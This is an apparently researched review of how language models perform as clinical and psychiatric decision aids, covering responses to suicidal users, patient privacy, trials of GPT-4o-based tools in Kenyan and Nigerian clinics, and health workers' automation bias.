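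*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025) assessed the open model OLMo-2-32b with the help of 43 therapists and trainees. It also found a risk in how the model responded to suicidal users. The more signs of suicide risk a user gave over a conversation, the less likely the model was to invite the user to keep talking, whereas a good clinician would become more likely to do so. The study covered only one model, and newer ones may behave differently, but a clinic should check for this problem before it lets any model interview patients.

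### When there is nobody to call

A chatbot's standard advice in a crisis is to ring a helpline or go to an emergency department. Goel and colleagues count a reply as a kind of refusal if it offers a referral instead of engaging with the person. In a district with no helpline, ambulance or emergency psychiatrist, such a reply is useless, and someone who rings a number that doesn't work may conclude that no help exists.

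Nobody seems to have tested how models respond when the user says the service isn't there. A clinic can reduce the problem by writing a local plan into the model's instructions. The plan might include the name of the nurse on duty, a trusted relative staying overnight, and a home visit the next day. In farming areas it should also include locking away pesticides, a common means of suicide there. The model should alert the nurse straight away, because it can't do these things itself.

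### Why risk categories predict so poorly

Clinicians have long sorted patients into high, medium and low risk, but this predicts individual suicides badly, mainly because suicide is rare even among people who are very unwell. A language model that sorted patients this way would face the same problem.

Suppose 10,000 people attend clinics with depression, and 20 of them will die by suicide within a year. Clinicians place 12 of the 20 in a high-risk group, along with one in five of everyone else. The high-risk group then contains 2,008 people, of whom 1,996 will not die by suicide. The other eight people who die were classed as low-risk. These numbers are invented, but screening a whole population for psychosis presents the same difficulty.

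Suicide risk also changes quickly. Someone can be calm at the clinic on Monday and desperate on Thursday after a quarrel. Some people hide their intentions. Under British guidelines, clinicians should not use such categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment.

Recognising that someone is suicidal today is a different and much more achievable task. A model could report the patient's exact words and remind the nurse to ask about intent, a plan and access to pesticides or medicines. It shouldn't print "low risk", because a busy nurse who reads that may stop asking questions.

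### Harm from the record itself

A person can lose a job or a marriage if the wrong people learn of a diagnosis, even a correct one. A diagnosis can be hard to keep private in a village, where the health worker may be a neighbour and the whole family may share a phone. A record of psychosis could lead to involuntary admission, and in some countries families or healers still chain people they consider mad.

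Fear of exposure can keep people away from care. In *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) cite research finding that soldiers are much less likely to seek treatment if they believe their commanders might see the records, and suggest that prisoners and refugees have similar reasons for distrust.

Attempting suicide is still a crime in some countries, often under laws that date from British rule, although Ghana and Malaysia repealed theirs in 2023. In countries with such a law, a patient who discloses an attempt is admitting to a crime. A nurse can ask about it in private and choose what to write down, but a model that stores the whole interview creates a verbatim record of the admission.

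Stigma and coercion after a psychiatric diagnosis are old problems. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI transcripts make them more common, but a searchable transcript could expose more about a patient than a one-line entry in a paper register.

### What leaves the clinic, and what can stay

When a nurse uses a cloud model, the device sends the notes to the supplier's computers, which are often in another country. If the patient speaks to the software, the recording may go too, perhaps to separate companies for transcription and translation. Encryption protects the data on the way, but the supplier normally has to decrypt the text to process it. Whether the supplier then deletes the text, keeps it or trains on it depends on the contract and the local law. Removing the patient's name gives only limited protection, because a few details can still identify someone. Anyone who knows the village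 could recognise a teacher whose son drowned in March.

A model that runs on the phone doesn't have to send data elsewhere. Bandara and colleagues built an app in which three small models each suggest a diagnosis and the software combines their votes. The app does this without an internet connection, saves a conversation only if the user chooses to, and encrypts what it saves.

| Concern | Cloud model | Model on the phone |
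|---|---|---|
| Could the supplier read the conversation? | Usually yes | No |
| Does it work without the internet? | No | Yes |
| Could a relative who can unlock the phone read saved notes? | Yes | Yes |
| How capable a model can the clinic use? | The best available | A small one |
| Could the supplier notice repeated mistakes? | Possibly | Only if the clinic reports them |

The last row is easy to overlook. The app collects no usage data. This protects patients, but its developers won't learn that it keeps missing mania unless somebody tells them.

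The app's accuracy is unclear. Bandara and colleagues describe the app as comparable to their earlier server version but give no accuracy figures. The training data were 500 simulated conversations covering five disorders: depression, generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Neither meningitis nor grief is among them. All three models were trained on the same conversations, so their agreement is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right.

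The three models together need about 5.7 gigabytes of working memory, nearly all that a mid-range phone has and more than many cheap phones have. In the only speed test, which was informal, the smallest model took about eight seconds to start replying, compared with about three for a cloud model.

Small models may also handle crises badly. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of suicidal or self-harm disclosures, the highest rate among the eight models tested. The app uses an older model from the same family, although that model's extra training may have changed how it responds.

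A district could instead run a larger model on a computer at its hospital. The patient's words would then leave the clinic but stay within the district, and the hospital would need someone who can keep the computer secure and running.

### Compared with leaving illness undetected

Most people with psychosis in low-resource settings never receive treatment, according to *Studying the context of psychoses to improve outcomes in Ethiopia (SCOPE)*, and severe mental disorders often shorten life by 10 to 15 years. These harms are documented and happening now, while the harms from models' mistakes in these settings are still mostly predictions. But using models would often help some patients and harm others, and a gain for one patient doesn't cancel an injury to another.

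A missed case is a new harm only if someone would otherwise have caught it. Where clinicians already miss most depression, a patient the model also misses is usually no worse off, unless the nurse takes the lack of a flag as reassurance. A false alarm is almost always a new harm, because clinicians would rarely have diagnosed that patient without the tool.

The balance is different for illnesses that families already notice. The feverish man's brother has brought him to the health centre because something is obviously wrong, and a mistaken answer could lead staff to send them home. It would be unacceptable for a model to miss such cases as often as it missed mild depression.

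The harm from a false alarm also depends a lot on what the nurse does with it. A clinic can tolerate many false alarms for depression if a flag leads to a conversation, a question about past mania and a return visit, but far fewer if it leads straight to a month's supply of amitriptyline.

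## What happened when language models were tried in African clinics?

Researchers have tried language models with real patients in clinics in Kenya and Nigeria. The studies cover general primary care, so most of the patients had physical complaints such as fevers, coughs or stomach trouble. Even so, these studies are the best evidence on what non-specialist health workers do with a model's advice in routine care.

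No comparable live trial in psychiatric diagnosis seems to exist. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, which covers research up to March 2026, found 14 studies of models supporting clinical decisions in mental health. Thirteen used written cases and the other used a simulated training exercise. The review left out specialised models, so it could have missed a trial of a purpose-built tool. Kenya's shamiriAI has analysed real counselling sessions but doesn't make diagnoses.

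### An app without a language model

The closest live trial in mental health tested a much simpler tool than a language model. Kohrt, Ojagbemi and colleagues (*An App-Based WHO Mental Health Guide for Depression Detection*, 2025) trained staff at government health centres in Nepal and Nigeria to use either the standard mhGAP guide or an app based on it. The app takes health workers through the patient's symptoms and prompts them to ask about suicide. Five to eight months after training, the researchers checked how many patients with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more had been diagnosed with depression.

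| Country | Detected with standard guide | Detected with app | Share of patients for whom staff used the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 15 of 92 (16%) | 22 of 91 (24%) | 10% |
| Nigeria | 25 of 75 (33%) | 67 of 76 (88%) | 82% |

The striking Nigerian result comes from only five health centres in each group. This was a feasibility study, so the researchers didn't test whether chance could explain the difference. In Nepal, two thirds of the staff with the app never used it to assess a patient, and a centre where nobody used it detected the most depression.

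A tool that succeeds in one country can therefore go unused in another. The trial also sets a higher standard for language models than unaided care does, because an app that follows fixed rules may already find most of the patients clinicians miss.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most patients. Its AI Consult software sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a section, such as the history or the diagnosis. A green mark means GPT-4o found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can ignore it after that.

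*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the software. After the first month, which Penda treated as a settling-in period, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors of every kind.

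| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

When two doctors rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). This makes the exact percentages hard to interpret, though random disagreement wouldn't by itself favour AI Consult.

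Patients didn't clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek more treatment elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

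The software alone made little difference in the early weeks, when 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then coached its clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them and told each clinician how they compared with the rest. The share of visits ending with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it. A health ministry that installed similar software without this support would probably see a smaller effect.

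Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. At that rate, a nurse who sees forty patients a day would need more than two extra hours.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and selected the doctors who rated the notes, and several of its staff were authors. This made a more independent trial especially valuable, though it doesn't mean the findings are wrong.

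### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

That trial followed almost immediately, at 16 Penda clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. This is a cluster-randomised trial, because each officer's patients form a cluster that receives the same kind of care.

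The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and experienced Kenyan family doctors judged the reported problems. Neither the research assistants nor the doctors knew which officers had AI Consult.

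Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77. A ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the plausible range was 0.55 to 1.08, so there may have been no benefit. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, and the range ran from 13 fewer to one more.

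The trial was large, but the researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

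The family doctors also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, and here AI Consult did much better. With it, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 68% higher for the completeness of the note and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Some of the improvement could be in the writing alone, because officers could copy GPT-4o's suggestions into their notes.

Running GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient. The $0.04 doesn't include the cost of building the software, maintaining it or training staff, so AI Consult may not have saved money overall.

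Fourteen patients treated with AI Consult died or were hospitalised, compared with 17 treated without it. An independent review attributed none of the serious events to the software. These numbers are reassuring about common harms but too small to rule out rare ones.

### How the adjusted result can favour AI Consult

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult, but the adjusted ratio favours it, probably because the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the patients in the trial saw an officer with AI Consult and 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with it and 585 saw one without it. Randomly assigning 103 officers doesn't guarantee an even spread of patients across 16 clinics.

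This can reverse a result. In an example with invented numbers for two clinics, Clinic B's patients are more seriously ill, so treatment fails more often there.

| | Failures without AI Consult | Failures with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

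AI Consult reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but it looks worse overall because most of its patients attend Clinic B, where failures are more common. An adjusted analysis avoids this by comparing patients within the same clinic. The real analysis also allowed for differences between officers, since a few officers with many patients and many failures can distort the raw rates.

In the trial itself, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This fits the explanation, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 results are weaker evidence than 14 separate successes would be. The adjusted ratio is a fairer comparison than the raw rates, but it doesn't show that AI Consult helped patients.

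### What clinicians did with the advice

The effect on patients may have been small because officers often didn't follow good advice. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of GPT-4o's red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in 28% of cases.

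Missing or ignoring an alert can be fatal. During the settling-in period of Korom and colleagues' study, an infant with a fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after AI Consult issued red alerts recommending oxygen. The alerts weren't yet reliably visible, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm.

An earlier version of AI Consult, used in 2024, gave more cause for concern. Clinicians had to press a button to get its advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested advice. The model, GPT-4o, gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (8%), most often by recommending an unsuitable medicine or leaving out an important diagnosis. Clinicians adopted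 at least part of that advice in 67 of the 115 visits (58%), but acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

The comparison between clinicians' adoption of harmful and helpful advice is probably unfair, so it is weak evidence that they prefer bad advice. In many of the most serious cases, GPT-4o's output supported a mistake already in the clinician's notes or didn't mention an omission. A clinician who then changed nothing could count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas adopting helpful advice meant changing the plan. Still, a clinician who is about to make a mistake is less likely to reconsider if the model's output supports it.

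GPT-4o's inventions and misreadings were less common, at 3% of visits. Some came from abbreviations, such as "FGC", which clinicians used for "fair general condition" and GPT-4o interpreted as female genital circumcision.

### Two plans for the same patient in Nigeria

The Kenyan reviewers judged care mainly from clinicians' written records. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) also used the judgments of doctors who had examined the same patients. The study covered 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, in the first half of 2025.

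Each patient went through the same steps:

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma interviewed the patient and wrote a plan, including a diagnosis, any tests and any medicines.
2. The worker received a language model's comments on the plan and wrote a revised version.
3. A physician at the clinic saw the patient separately, made the real decisions and treated the patient.
4. The physician later compared the worker's two plans without being told which was the revised one.

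Neither of the worker's plans affected treatment, so the researchers could study bad advice without exposing patients to it. But workers might have been more or less careful if their plans had been used to treat patients.

After getting the model's advice, the workers changed the medicines in 54% of plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

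The physicians saw little difference between the original and revised plans. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only about one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be chance. Diagnoses didn't improve. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a necessary medicine or instruction, but they contained more useless tests. In about half the cases, the physicians thought the two plans would do equal harm.

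As a further check, the researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had asked for the tests.

| Condition | Patients who had it | Test in original plan | Test in revised plan | Test ordered by physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 2.6% | 54% | 50% | 24% |
| Urinary infection | 4.2% | 8% | 12% | 4% |
| Anaemia | 10.9% | 9% | 15% | 5% |

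The model rightly discouraged some malaria tests, since the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. Its advice led workers to drop 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model's advice was to confirm a positive result before treating, but the worker deleted the test and left the malaria medicine in the plan.

The advice led workers to order extra anaemia tests. Results were known for 27 of the patients tested, and only one was positive. For urinary infection, one of 15 was positive. The extra testing therefore found hardly any more illness, and treatment choices for the three conditions didn't clearly improve either.

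The physicians were an imperfect standard too, so a plan that moved closer to theirs wasn't always better. They ordered far fewer unnecessary tests than the workers, but failed to test most of the patients who had anaemia.

### Why reviewers and on-site physicians disagreed

Physicians from a teaching hospital in Kano also compared the two plans for 59 of the patients. They used the worker's notes, the on-site physician's notes and the test results, but never met the patients. They found errors in about 63% of the original plans, and 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a drop in errors of only four percentage points, which could be due to chance. The Kano physicians also preferred the revised plan much more often than the original, while the on-site physicians showed no clear preference.

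High blood pressure is part of the explanation. The model often advised workers to do more about it, and the reviewers rated this advice more highly than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have better understood the long-term risk of stroke. The on-site physicians had spoken to the patients and may have doubted that these patients would take a daily tablet for years, or thought other problems were more urgent. The study can't show which group was right.

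A more general explanation is that advice can make a plan more thorough without making it fit the patient. Suppose a clinical officer's note says only that a woman has had headaches for two months. On a model's advice, the officer adds a blood pressure check, questions about mood and a return visit to the plan. A reviewer would reasonably rate the revised plan higher. But a physician who has met the woman and learned that she can't sleep because of her husband's violence would see that both plans miss the main problem.

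Abaluck and colleagues chose these 59 patients because the on-site physician had either judged the original plan very harmful or seen a large change between the two plans, so the disagreement might be larger or smaller in ordinary cases. Even so, the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that care in Kenya improved as much as the notes did.

Some of the Kenyan improvement was probably real, since better note-writing alone can't explain the fall in spending on antibiotics. But a model that comments on notes will tend to improve whatever reviewers can see in them. Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits, and GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. AI Consult's suggestions may have led to notes that another model was especially likely to rate well.

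### Why workers barely separated good advice from bad

In Nigeria, the model made almost four suggestions per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether each would bring the worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's. About 53% would have, 35% would have moved it further away and the rest were unclear. Workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it away, so they chose hardly better than at random.

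A worker who doesn't know when to test for anaemia needs advice, but the same lack of knowledge makes bad advice hard to recognise. Good and bad advice can both sound sensible, and the workers didn't learn from patients' later progress which suggestions had been right. At the end of the study, 56% of the workers said that the model sometimes made errors, but they had reported errors in only 0.5% of cases, possibly because reporting one meant extra paperwork.

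Missing information was also part of the problem, but better notes alone wouldn't solve it. The researchers replaced the worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's and ran the model again. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

A worker's approval is a weak safeguard if the worker can't tell which suggestions are wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, could weaken it further. Given these results, the invented example of a nurse who accepts two thirds of a model's correct suggestions looks optimistic, and the nurse might accept nearly as many of the wrong ones.

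### What carries over to psychiatry

The findings about clinicians' behaviour probably apply to psychiatry better than the findings about patients' health do. A nurse who ignores a good alert about pneumonia could just as easily ignore one about mania. Coaching and the quality of the notes would also matter.

The reduction in history-taking errors is the most encouraging result for psychiatry, because diagnosis there depends so much on asking the right questions. But the doctors judged these errors from the notes, so they couldn't tell whether clinicians had asked more questions or only written down more of the answers. Penda also had to make its alerts about missing history more lenient, because they interrupted clinicians too often. That may be reasonable when a patient has a cough, but not when the clinician hasn't asked about past mania.

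Penda reserved its red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. For the man with a fever who heard his neighbours plotting, such an alert could be more useful than any psychiatric suggestion.

The Kenyan trial provides very little evidence about psychiatric patients. It grouped "neurologic and psychiatric" diagnoses into one category, which covered 13% of patients, and reported no separate results for depression or psychosis. If treatment failed as often in this category as in the whole trial, there were only about 26 failures, too few to detect any but a very large effect. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency care or lacked the mental capacity to consent, which would have ruled out many people with delirium or severe psychosis.

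Fourteen days is also too short to judge the treatment of depression, since antidepressants usually take several weeks to have their full effect. Suppose an officer correctly diagnoses depression in the woman with headaches and starts treatment. She could count as a treatment failure if she returns after ten days still unable to sleep, but as a success if another officer gives her painkillers and she doesn't come back. A trial in psychiatry would need to follow patients for months.

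Penda's clinics are also unusual in being urban and having laboratories, electronic records and regular audits of care. A rural health centre has more room for improvement, but its staff may be unable to act on good advice. The Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. A current model would probably give better advice, but the results would still depend on the clinician's notes and on whether a busy clinician used the advice well.

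The researchers in Kano used laboratory tests to settle malaria diagnoses, but a trial in psychiatry couldn't do this for most diagnoses. Health workers would also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. They may never find out that they wrongly diagnosed depression, whereas a negative test can correct a wrong suspicion of malaria within minutes.

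## Do health workers notice when the model is wrong?

In Nigeria, community health workers followed a language model's unhelpful suggestions almost as often as its helpful ones. One likely cause is automation bias, which can begin well before a worker decides whether to accept a suggestion.

Suppose the woman with headaches and poor sleep once had ten days of mania. The nurse enters a few notes and the model suggests depression. The nurse then asks about low mood, guilt and appetite, and the answers fit, because bipolar depression has much the same symptoms. Checking further would take ten minutes she doesn't have, and she would need to know that past mania matters. She accepts the suggestion with real evidence for it, but she looked for that evidence only because the model had suggested depression.

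An experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* produced a similar loop. An AI system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective in them. Physicians who thought the AI was unreliable were no less affected.

Following bad advice is called an error of commission. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of software that reads heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary drugs in 10%.

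An error of omission happens when a clinician fails to act because no alert appeared. For example, a nurse who is used to a red alert for a missing temperature might not take a feverish man's temperature when the software is down. Omissions are harder to study than errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice, because there is no bad advice to trace them to. Most experiments give clinicians deliberately wrong suggestions, so they measure only errors of commission.

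### Trained doctors and planted errors

The most direct test with a language model is a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references.

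The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's register entry, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but says a trained doctor should be able to identify them. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. According to Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), another registration of the trial, physicians could earn points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the next steps.

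| Measure | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of the six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. Only about 70% of participants consulted GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger. But every group had access to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

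A doctor may also agree with a wrong suggestion because she would have made the same mistake anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and made suggestions, which the doctors could see in only some of the consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% of the time if they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, and the 39% can't be automation bias because the suggestion was hidden from those doctors. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it.

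In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't. This is somewhat reassuring, because the doctors evidently weren't copying the assessment wholesale, but it also means there was little sign that they used its good ideas.

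These doctors were in a very different position from a community health worker. The written cases gave them the relevant facts, and they could check the model's advice against years of medical training. The Pakistani physicians also had about 12 minutes per case and no patients waiting. A health worker with less time and training would probably catch fewer errors, although she may know things about the patient that a written case would leave out, such as a recent death in the family.

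### A friendly chatbot in Rajasthan

India has nearly a million community health workers called ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), most of them women with a high-school education. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 of them mock-ups of a chatbot's answers about maternal and child health. Half the answers were wrong. Each worker saw four and was asked whether she would follow the advice.

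On clear questions, such as when to give a vaccine, the workers would have followed 85% of the correct answers and 59% of the wrong ones. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family refuses a hospital birth, the figures were about 85% and 62%. The workers could therefore tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent, but would still have followed most of the wrong ones.

The chatbot's tone made a very large difference. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote four versions with the same content but different tones, and asked the workers which they preferred.

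| How the chatbot presented its advice | Wrong advice followed, clear questions | Wrong advice followed, harder questions | Times preferred, out of 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As plain information | 56% | 53% | 22 |
| As what most local ASHAs do | 57% | 80% | 36 |
| As a story about a fellow ASHA | 90% | 100% | 53 |
| As health department guidelines | 9% | 7% | 11 |

Workers were most likely to be misled by the version they liked best. One worker accepted the chatbot's false advice that a child who misses a measles and rubella vaccine at nine months shouldn't get it later. She had never heard this before, but the chatbot attributed it to a colleague, so she assumed it was a new rule. The official version made workers slow down and compare the advice with their training.

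Each percentage in the table is based on only about 15 answers, and the workers saw screenshots instead of using a chatbot for months. The official tone might also backfire in psychiatry. It worked by reminding the ASHAs of what they had learned, and a worker who has never learned about bipolar disorder has nothing to compare the advice with.

*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes two other studies of ASHAs. In one, they often treated AI as infallible. In the other, many misread even simple visual explanations of its predictions. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study, however, nearly a third of workers trusted traditional resources more than ChatGPT.

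### Who can tell good advice from bad?

Two experiments tested good and bad advice on people with different levels of expertise, and one of them involved a psychiatric diagnosis. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 American clinicians and trainees to read children's records and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. In half of the cases, software built on a small language model suggested a diagnosis and underlined sentences that matched DSM-5 criteria.

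In the other experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment in detail.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Less experienced, good advice | Less experienced, bad advice | More experienced, good advice | More experienced, bad advice |
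|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism referral | 69% (11 of 16) | 0% (0 of 4) | 56% (9 of 16) | 67% (4 of 6) |
| Mammograms | 80% | 20% | 82% | 46% |

The autism result includes only ten decisions made with bad advice, so it would be weak evidence on its own. It's more believable because the mammogram study found the same pattern. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, also reports that experts are less likely to follow wrong advice. In the autism study, participants were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right.

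Expertise only partly protects health workers from a model's mistakes. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for written cases. A panel of experts had scored each drug from 0 (worst choice) to 1 (best). The clinicians averaged 0.36 without advice and 0.30 when a computer recommended a poor choice. With good recommendations they averaged 0.38, a gain that could be due to chance. They rated the bad recommendations as slightly less useful but still scored worse with them. The recommendations were simulated and the study predates today's chatbots, though there's no obvious reason psychiatrists would be harder to mislead now.

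Less experienced clinicians also have the most to gain from a language model's help, which *PsychBench* (2025) found particularly useful to junior psychiatrists. The workers who most need this help are therefore often the least able to judge it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 patients, and a nurse and a psychiatrist both accept everything it suggests. Suppose also that their own mistakes are independent of the model's.

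| Out of 100 patients | Nurse | Psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the model | 30 | 80 |
| Mistakes the model corrects | 49 | 14 |
| Correct diagnoses the model spoils | 9 | 24 |
| Correct with the model | 70 | 70 |

Accepting the model's diagnoses without question is a good policy for this nurse, at least on average, but a bad one for the psychiatrist. A nurse who does this adds no protection against the model's mistakes, so a health ministry shouldn't count her approval as a safety check. The nine diagnoses she loses could also be the most important ones, such as an obvious psychosis.

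*From model failure to system harm* cites research arguing that meaningful oversight requires knowledge, mental space, authority and a real opportunity to intervene. A busy nurse with little psychiatric training may have the authority to overrule a model but lack the knowledge and time to do it well.

### When good advice goes unused

Health workers can also make the opposite error and ignore correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts considered most of AI Consult's red alerts sound, but Kenyan clinical officers fully followed only a fifth of the alerts.

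One reason health workers can miss a model's errors is alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because so few of them matter. This is hard to avoid when a disorder is rare, because most warnings are then likely to be false alarms. If only 5% of the people a tool flags for psychosis have it, a nurse who dismisses every flag will be right 95% of the time, and she will seldom find out about the cases she missed.

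Advice that doesn't fit the clinic also reduces clinicians' trust. Penda's clinicians complained that AI Consult sometimes recommended medicines unavailable in Kenya and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that such errors led clinicians to ignore many of its useful recommendations.

The complaints come from Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, who studied the 2024 push-button version of AI Consult. Over eight months, clinicians went from using it in 4% of visits to 47%, helped by repeated training and support from colleagues. Some used it routinely, while others saved it for complex or unclear cases.

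A tool that clinicians must ask for help works for a puzzling rash, but much less well for depression. The woman with headaches doesn't look like a difficult case, so a clinical officer who never considers depression has no reason to press the button. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will underuse any such tool. Penda's later version comments automatically, which solves this problem but makes alert fatigue more likely. Korom and colleagues describe the redesign as an attempt to intervene at key decisions without causing alert fatigue.

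Clinicians preferred short answers, choosing the summarised advice in 61% of their interactions with the model and the comprehensive version in 15%. A short answer is more likely to be read, but it gives the reader less reasoning to check.

Clinicians' ratings did not help find errors. They rated 31% of the responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up, but Kenyan doctors who reviewed a sample of visits from the same year found potentially harmful advice in 8%. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, another Kenyan study, 92% of users agreed that a tool for newborn care was useful, while experts judged 75% of its recommendations fully correct. Because a tool can be useful and still often wrong, a clinic needs a way to find errors that doesn't depend on users' complaints.

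### Loss of skill

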